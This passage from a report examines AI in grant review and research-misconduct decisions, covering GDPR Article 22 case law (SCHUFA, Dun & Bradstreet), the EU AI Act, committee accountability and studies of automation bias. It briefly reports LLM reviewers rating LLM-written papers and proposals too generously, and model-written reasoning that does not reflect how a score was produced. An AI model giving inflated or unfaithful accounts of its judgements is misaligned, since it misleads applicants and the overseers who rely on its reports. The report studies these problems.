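The trial is a safe way to start because no applicant can lose a grant through it. To be useful, it should report more than a correlation. UKRI could count the funded proposals that the AI system scored in the lowest fifth, and check whether they come mainly from particular fields or unusual kinds of research. It could also run the system several times on each proposal, and compare its errors with those of a single human reviewer on the same proposals. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant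 peer review?* project, which produced the test on 2,267 proposals, plans to simulate adding LLM scores to the review process and to study the effects on equality and diversity.

Even with a good result, UKRI would still have to decide whether it wants a person to judge every proposal. If it then let AI make funding decisions, it would depart from the joint statement, which requires funders that go beyond the shared position to say so explicitly.

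## The SCHUFA ruling and automated decisions in EU law

Most of the rules that keep AI out of grant review are funders' own policies. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also limits the decisions that software may make about people. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself break Article 22 if someone else relies heavily on it.

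### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
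- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Article 22 includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The GDPR's examples of what a profile might predict include performance at work, reliability and behaviour. A score for a researcher's risk of misconduct would easily count as profiling.

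### The credit score and the bank

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely a person is to repay a loan. It calculates a score by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

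The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
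2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score met this condition because it came from automated profiling.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU ruled that a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

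The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA could then refuse to explain the score to OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The result depends on a finding of fact about how banks use the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* infers that human involvement at the bank made no difference because staff followed the score almost every time. That is a fair reading of the outcome, but the judges didn't examine what bank staff actually did, and they set no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong".

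### The explanation a person is owed

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. Yet the score it disclosed showed that her credit was very good.

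In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and why it produced its result. Without one, they couldn't effectively use their right to contest the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and let the person understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because few people could understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

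A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance.

These requirements would be hard to meet with some of the tools used on research. The paper-mill classifier for cancer papers doesn't show which features produced a score, and the CJEU said that complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining. An LLM's explanation of its own score might not describe the procedure "actually applied" either. The "la Caixa" Foundation's method of recalculating a score with each section left out is closer to what the judges suggested, although it shows only which section mattered, not what was wrong with it.

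### A university that opens inquiries on a risk score

Both rulings concern credit, so how they apply to research is not settled law. Suppose a university in the EU buys a program that gives each of its 2,000 researchers a misconduct risk score based on their retractions and flagged papers. The university's policy is to open an inquiry into anyone who scores above 80.

The program clearly evaluates individuals, because the university adds up the flags for each author and is therefore profiling people. This would be less clear if the program scored only papers.

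Whether an inquiry affects someone significantly is harder to decide. The researcher may have to hand over a laptop, answer an allegation and wait months for a promotion, even though an inquiry can't usually end in a finding of misconduct and the university should keep it confidential. An inquiry with these consequences would probably count as significant, but a check of one paper that the researcher never hears about probably wouldn't. The SCHUFA holding also refers specifically to contracts, and opening an inquiry neither creates nor ends one. Article 22 isn't limited to contracts, so a court could extend the reasoning to inquiries.

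The case would then depend on what the integrity officer does with the scores. If 50 researchers score above 80 and the officer opens 49 inquiries, the score determines the outcome "in almost all cases", as it did at the bank. If the officer reads the papers, dismisses 35 of the 50 and writes down why, the score has only determined whom the officer looked at first. It is unclear where between these two examples a court would draw the line.

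If Article 22 applies, the university would struggle to find an exception. Automatic inquiries are hardly necessary for an employment contract when an officer could read the papers first. Staff can't easily refuse their employer's request for consent. A national law that only requires universities to investigate misconduct probably wouldn't be enough, because the law must authorise the automated decision and include safeguards.

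The company that sells the scores could be in SCHUFA's position even if it insists that universities make all the decisions, because that argument failed for SCHUFA. But a score that starts a misconduct case doesn't make the finding automated if a committee later examines the whole record and reaches its own conclusion.

### A funder that rejects on a model's ranking

Suppose the biologist applies to a funder in the EU that uses an LLM to score every proposal and rejects the lower half unread. CRANE did something similar, but it is British, and the UK has its own version of the GDPR.

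The decision is automated because no person considered the biologist's proposal, even if an official chose to cut half of the proposals. The funder's better argument is that the decision was about a project rather than a person, particularly if the model was given no names and the grant would go to a university. That argument would be much weaker if the criteria included the applicant's track record or if the award were a personal fellowship. The "la Caixa" Foundation, at least, assumes that the EU limits are relevant to its scheme.

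The funder could also argue that the biologist has lost very little, since only one applicant in 20 would have won. But most job applicants are unsuccessful too, and the preamble to the GDPR gives automated recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of a decision the regulation covers. The CJEU also didn't question whether losing a €10 phone contract was significant enough. Losing the chance of a three-year research grant seems at least as serious.

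Human readers at the "la Caixa" Foundation restored about a third of flagged proposals, so a flag led to removal in about two-thirds of cases, well short of "almost all". Their review contributed to the decisions, whereas an official who approves a list of 300 rejections in ten minutes adds almost nothing.

Article 22 wouldn't necessarily rule out an automated first screening. If the grant agreement is a contract, the funder could claim that it has too many applications to select grantees any other way. That claim would be hard to sustain, since other funders manage with quick human readings. Even if the claim succeeded, the funder would have to let the biologist contest the rejection and ask for a person to look at the proposal. A scheme with no appeal would therefore be unlawful under both the contract and consent exceptions.

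### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In education, they include evaluating learning outcomes and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. In employment, they include recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. The Act doesn't mention research misconduct or research grants, so most of this table is inference.

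| Use of AI | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Watching students for cheating in an exam | High-risk (education) |
| Running an AI-text detector on coursework | Unclear, but probably high-risk if the result affects the mark |
| Scoring staff for misconduct risk | High-risk (employment) |
| Indexing the files in a misconduct case | Exempt if it only prepares for human work and doesn't profile anyone |
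| Choosing research projects to fund | Not high-risk |
| Choosing people for salaried fellowships | Possibly high-risk (employment) |

An accusation that a doctoral student falsified an image in a journal article doesn't fit the education category well, because the article is not a test. But many doctoral students in Europe are also employees, so the employment category may apply.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intends for it. An image-screening program sold to journals isn't high-risk merely because its output might later be used in a disciplinary case. But a university that starts using the program to monitor staff may take on the maker's legal duties.

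The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the explanation under the GDPR, this one is available even if a person made the decision.

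Universities have time to prepare for the high-risk duties. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains that these were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that both the EU's member states and the European Parliament wanted to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amending law sets that date and, according to Digital Policy Alert, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

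### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate bill on data protection. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the change as moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. The digital-rights network EDRi was particularly concerned that the new wording would make it easier for organisations to use the contract exception.

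The change has not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, left Article 22 as it was. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council announced that it had agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* doesn't mention Article 22 among the changes, so the Council may well still want to keep the article unchanged. But the final position does differ from the early text, which had dropped a new definition of scientific research. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the October position includes one. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament agrees its own position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org,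 still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, Article 22 applies as the SCHUFA ruling interpreted it.

### The risk of token sign-off

One objection to these rules is that they encourage organisations to hire someone to sign whatever the software recommends. The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long been a concern. If a signature is enough to avoid Article 22, applicants could be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because they would lose the right to contest an automated decision and the funder could truthfully tell them that a person had decided.

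The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off, since a score can count as the decision even when the bank formally makes its own. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the gap in protection arose because each could refer OQ, the loan applicant, to the other. A funder that runs its own model has all the information itself, so a court might see less need to treat the score as the decision. However, the CJEU read Article 22 broadly to stop organisations from getting around it, and a token signature would be a way to get around it. The second argument seems stronger, but a court would have to settle the point.

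A court would also need some way to recognise a token signature. Useful evidence would include how long the official spent on each case, what they read and whether they had the authority to disagree. The share of recommendations they overrule isn't enough, because someone who confirms 98 flags out of 100 may be careless or may have a very accurate program. A funder could also test the official by mixing a few strong, unflagged proposals into the pile and labelling them as flagged. If the official rejected those too, the human check would be worth very little.

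## What makes a committee answerable for its reasons

A committee is answerable for a decision if the person affected can ask why, get a reason from someone with the authority to change the result, and try to show that the reason is wrong. This depends on who examined the evidence, who wrote the reason and who can reopen the case, so a human signature on the decision doesn't guarantee it.

### Seven decisions compared

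The table compares an ordinary US misconduct finding with six decisions that involved software.

| Decision | Who chose the criterion | Who saw the underlying material | Who wrote the reason | Who could challenge it | Who bore the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US misconduct finding | The field and the regulator | The committee | The committee | The respondent, from the draft onwards | The respondent |
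| Image query at a cancer journal | The publisher | An editor and the author | An editor | The author, before publication | The author, mostly in time |
| Statcheck report on PubPeer | The program's developers | Nobody before posting | The program | The author, in public | The author |
| Paper-mill flag on a cancer manuscript | The researchers who chose the training papers | Editors | Editors | The author, without knowing about the flag | The author |
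| "la Caixa" filter | Past reviewers, through their scores | Two readers | Two readers | Nobody, as of 2024 | The applicant |
| CRANE triage | Unclear | Nobody, until the promised reassessment | No person | Applicants, by protesting | The applicant |
| SCHUFA credit score | SCHUFA | SCHUFA | Nobody | The loan applicant, in court | The loan applicant |

The last column hardly varies. A wrong flag harms the person judged but usually has no consequences for whoever chose the criterion, who therefore has little reason to look for mistakes. The other columns vary a lot. At the cancer journals that screened images, an editor looked at the pictures, wrote the query and could accept the author's answer. The loan applicant in the SCHUFA case could find nobody who both knew how the score was produced and accepted responsibility for the refusal.

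Some of the software's outputs are also easier to check than others. An author can compare two images or recalculate a p-value, but an editor has to take a paper-mill score on trust. Even a checkable output protects people only if someone checks it in time, and nobody checked statcheck's reports before they went online.

Some AI outputs can't be checked even when anyone can read the source. Two readers could agree on everything a proposal says and still disagree about whether a program was right to call it out of scope, because they disagree about how close its connection to the call has to be.

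Ease of checking also affects how well human review works. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that an AI system's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but reduce this over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Copied images fit this description because they are hard to find by eye but take seconds to confirm. A score for a grant proposal doesn't, since checking it properly would mean reviewing the proposal.

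### The argument for committee responsibility

The argument that a committee must make its own judgement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Applying a standard to a new kind of case partly settles what the standard means.
2. The institution owes the person affected a reason from someone with the authority to change the outcome.
3. A model's score or generated explanation is not that person's reason.
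4. The committee therefore has to form the judgement itself and stand behind it.

Each step faces a serious objection.

### New cases and consistent errors

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the first premise with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates, and the decision makes the rule more definite. Research standards work the same way. Suppose a biologist cleans up a blurred microscope image with AI software that fills in missing detail. The field accepts brightening a whole image and condemns pasting in extra cells, but it may not yet have a view on this. Whether or not a committee calls the image falsified, its decision helps define "accepted practice" for other laboratories. A classifier trained on old cases would also score the image, and its threshold would settle the question without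 anyone considering it.

The premise doesn't apply to routine checks, such as whether a budget is under the limit. A program can do those checks, as long as someone corrects its mistakes.

The best objection is that human committees settle standards inconsistently. Reviewers of British grant proposals barely agree with one another, so whether an applicant gets funded depends partly on who reads the proposal. A model with a fixed bias would at least treat similar applicants alike, which might be fairer than leaving funding partly to chance.

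If panels reject half of all good proposals at random, a researcher who applies three times with a good project has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of being funded at least once. If a model always rejects the same half, such as projects on unusual subjects, its error rate in each round is also 50%, but the researchers in that half are never funded, however often they apply.

LLM reviewers seem to share some biases. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLMs gave higher scores to papers that LLMs had written, and the pattern held across several models. The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs of papers on the same topic with the largest gaps in the LLMs' scores. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. Because these pairs were extreme, the result doesn't show how large the bias usually is.

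Consistent errors are easier to correct than inconsistent ones. When Chris Hartgerink learned that statcheck had made the same mistake on 151 papers, he could rescan them all with a newer version. Nobody can do that for decisions a panel made while tired. However, someone first has to recognise the pattern as an error, which requires a view of what the standard should be. This is an argument for committees to supervise software closely, and perhaps to publish more of their own decisions so that later committees can be more consistent.

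### Reasons that people make up afterwards

The second premise seems to depend on reasons explaining decisions, but panel members sometimes vote on an impression and find reasons afterwards. When they do, it is unclear why an institution should owe anyone those reasons.

A committee is answerable for its reasons because it has to reconsider if the respondent disproves the reason it gave, even if its members had made up their minds because she seemed evasive. A stated reason can be a good test of whether a decision is justified even if it poorly describes how people reached that decision.

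A biased committee can usually find a respectable reason for whatever it wants to do, and an appeal body that sees one case at a time may not notice. Comparing reasons across many cases would help, as would recording what members thought before they discussed each case.

Lotteries are a harder problem for the second premise. Losing applicants get no individual reason, yet a lottery can be fair because the funder can defend the method and losing implies nothing about the proposal. The premise is therefore strongest for misconduct findings and rejections on merit, and weak when a panel considers several proposals equally good and can't fund them all.

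### Explanations that a model writes

An applicant might well prefer a model's reasons to a person's, because a detailed paragraph about a flaw in Table 3 is more useful than "the methods are unconvincing". *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT referred to specific figures, tables, sections and equations much more often than human reviewers did.

But a precise review can still reflect poor judgement. The same study found that LLMs gave higher ratings than people. Although the prompt didn't require a recommendation, phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

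A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it produced its score. Many LLMs generate step-by-step "reasoning" before an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this text didn't reliably reflect the process behind the answer, and points out that users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written. Without reporting an experiment of its own, the paper argues that explanations in the form of human reasoning make people more willing to defer to a model, and that developers and trainers should discourage users from asking models for reasons.

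Both people and models can misdescribe how they reached a decision. The more important difference between them is what happens when someone disproves the stated reason. If a panel member marks down an application for lacking a control group and the applicant shows that it is on page 7, the panel member has to change the score or defend it on another ground, and others can see the switch. When a funder disproves a model's explanation, the score can stay the same, and running the model again may produce a different explanation.

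A practical test is whether the outcome would change if the stated reason proved false. When an official checks a model's draft against the file, agrees with it and would reverse the decision if it were wrong, they have adopted its reason as their own, much as a judge may adopt a clerk's draft. The third premise therefore rules out sending an AI draft that no one has checked and adopted in this way, but not AI drafting itself.

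RoRI's handbook for funders is more permissive about opaque software, stating that AI nobody can explain may still be compatible with accountability if the funder documents its use well and evaluates and reduces the risks. This is reasonable for a program that matches proposals to reviewers, because the reviewers still give reasons. It is much less convincing for a program that rejects proposals.

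### Panels with too little time

A committee can form its own judgement only if it has time to read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It also cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that researchers had inserted, whereas GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Insisting on a committee's own judgement may not help anyone if its members have time only to skim.

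This objection is weak in misconduct cases because they are rare and each can damage a career, so it is reasonable for universities to have people read the evidence that matters. It is much stronger for funders, but they can reduce the number of judgements by limiting applications per person, asking for short outlines first or using lotteries. Software can also search documents and check figures, which leaves reviewers more time for judgement.

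Even if all the premises are true, they don't show that the decision needs a committee rather than one competent official. One official is probably enough for a small travel grant. Misconduct cases need more people, partly so that members can challenge one another's reasons before the respondent has to.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Committee responsibility means little in practice if members tend to repeat the machine's output. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and compare doctors' answers with known diagnoses.

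*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

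Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

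Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. At those rates, the tool would improve laypeople's average accuracy only if it were right more than 21/(13 + 21), or 62%, of the time. The hypothetical paper-mill screen, whose flags were right 27% of the time, would be well below that threshold if committee members treated each flag as advice to conclude that a paper was fraudulent.

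The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI's advice was bad, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. A misconduct committee may resemble both groups, since its members know the science but often know little about detectors.

Other evidence suggests that the order matters less. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 US doctors worked with a customised GPT-4. They averaged 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they saw it second, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Order should matter more when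 a tool is often wrong, as a screening program can be when real cases are rare.

The AI's result also supports wider automation, at least for tasks with a known correct answer. It is less relevant to deciding what a field should accept, because those decisions have no known correct answer to check against.

Ordinary reviewers may be worst at noticing mistakes in applying standards. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures supposedly extracted by an AI system from companies' emissions reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules on which emissions counted. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but they also rejected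 correct figures more often.

Experts doing familiar work often perform better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the trial didn't test how they respond to errors. Evidence on time pressure is mixed too, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

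The closest comparison to a funding panel comes from ICML. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the work. Papers had an average score of 3.31 and an acceptance rate of 27.0% under the ban, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% under the limited-use policy. Allowing limited help seems to have had almost no effect on average outcomes.

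However, many reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey to breaking the rules: 22.5% of those under the ban had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy had used one in a forbidden way. The experiment compares two policies, so it can't show what happens when a reviewer lets a model do the judging. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of another conference, which found that AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores than other reviews of the same papers and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. That earlier study wasn't randomised, and reviewers who use AI may simply be more generous.

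### Why requiring human oversight isn't enough

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Hindi (2025), in the University of Michigan news item *Green*, reports him adding that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

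Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan.

His first claim is a little too pessimistic in light of the later trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so institutions can influence it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one way of reducing it with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them were told how accurate the model was on a standard test and saw a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could be as small as 1.4 points and the ratings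 came from three other LLMs.

These results make Green's proposal look practical. If researchers can plant errors in six medical cases and measure how many doctors catch them, a funder can do the same with its own readers before relying on them.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) analyzes several high-profile accidents in which the human operator took the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a badly designed system the operator absorbs the damage and protects the technology's reputation. An official who approves hundreds of AI rejections in an afternoon is in this position.

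Naming a responsible person therefore isn't enough. That person also needs time to read, access to the original material and real authority to disagree.

### Arrangements that keep a committee responsible

Eight arrangements would deal with most of these failures.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the criteria and threshold before the tool runs | The program's output becomes the standard |
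| Record members' views before they see the output | Members adopt the machine's view as their own |
| Cite evidence, not scores, in the written reasons | A number takes the place of a reason |
| Tell the affected person about the tool and its output | The one person who could spot the error never hears of it |
| Check a sample of unflagged cases | Nobody notices what the tool misses |
| Name the person who makes the final decision | Everyone refers the complaint to someone else |
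| Provide an independent appeal | The committee defends its own mistake |
| Give a named official the power to withdraw the tool | A faulty tool stays in use |

A funder can easily fix its criteria first, because it already publishes them. It can also decide in advance how weak a proposal must look to be denied full review, rather than choose a threshold that happens to match its reviewers' capacity. A misconduct committee may have to work out the accepted practice during the case, but it can still write down the questions it wants the software to help with and explain any later changes to them.

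Independent first views are harder to arrange in misconduct cases because a flag often starts the case. Members can still examine the original image files and note what they see before seeing a similarity score or an AI summary. They should also keep those notes out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues found that people's answers can influence the model's too. When doctors entered their answers first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a committee shares its suspicions with an LLM, the output may therefore repeat them and appear to confirm them.

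A committee can check its written reasons by deleting every score from the draft and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. A score can stay if it is itself evidence on a disputed point, such as who wrote a passage. Dismissing a flag should take no more paperwork than accepting one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people reported fewer errors when they also had to supply the correct value, so an integrity officer who has to justify only dismissals will probably dismiss too few flags.

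Funders told DORA that "disclosing AI use" is becoming hard to define now that everyday programs such as Microsoft Office include AI features. A workable disclosure rule would cover any tool that selected, ranked, summarised or assessed material in the case, but not a spelling checker. Many ICML reviewers ignored a clear ban on AI use, so a chair shouldn't rely on declarations alone. The chair would learn more by asking each member to explain their reasons aloud.

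RoRI's handbook recommends regularly assessing a sample of cases without AI and comparing the results. A university should sample figures or documents rather than people, so that nobody comes under suspicion through random selection.

The handbook also distinguishes people who take part in each decision from people who only supervise the system. The named decision-maker should state which role they had. Someone who only looked at overall error rates shouldn't sign a letter that implies they read the proposal.

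An appeal should go to someone outside the committee who can change the result and who looks at the original material before the software's output. Funders who fear that every rejected applicant will appeal could limit appeals to factual errors, such as a statement that a proposal has no risk assessment when it does. That would leave scientific judgement to the panel while giving applicants a remedy for the mistakes that are most likely when nobody has read the proposal.

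The power to withdraw a tool is useful only if someone knows when to use it. The institution could set a limit in advance, such as the share of sampled cases the tool may get wrong, and make sure its contract with the supplier allows it to stop using the tool. Withdrawing the tool does nothing for people it has already harmed, so the institution should also record which version contributed to each decision. It can then find those people's cases and decide them again.
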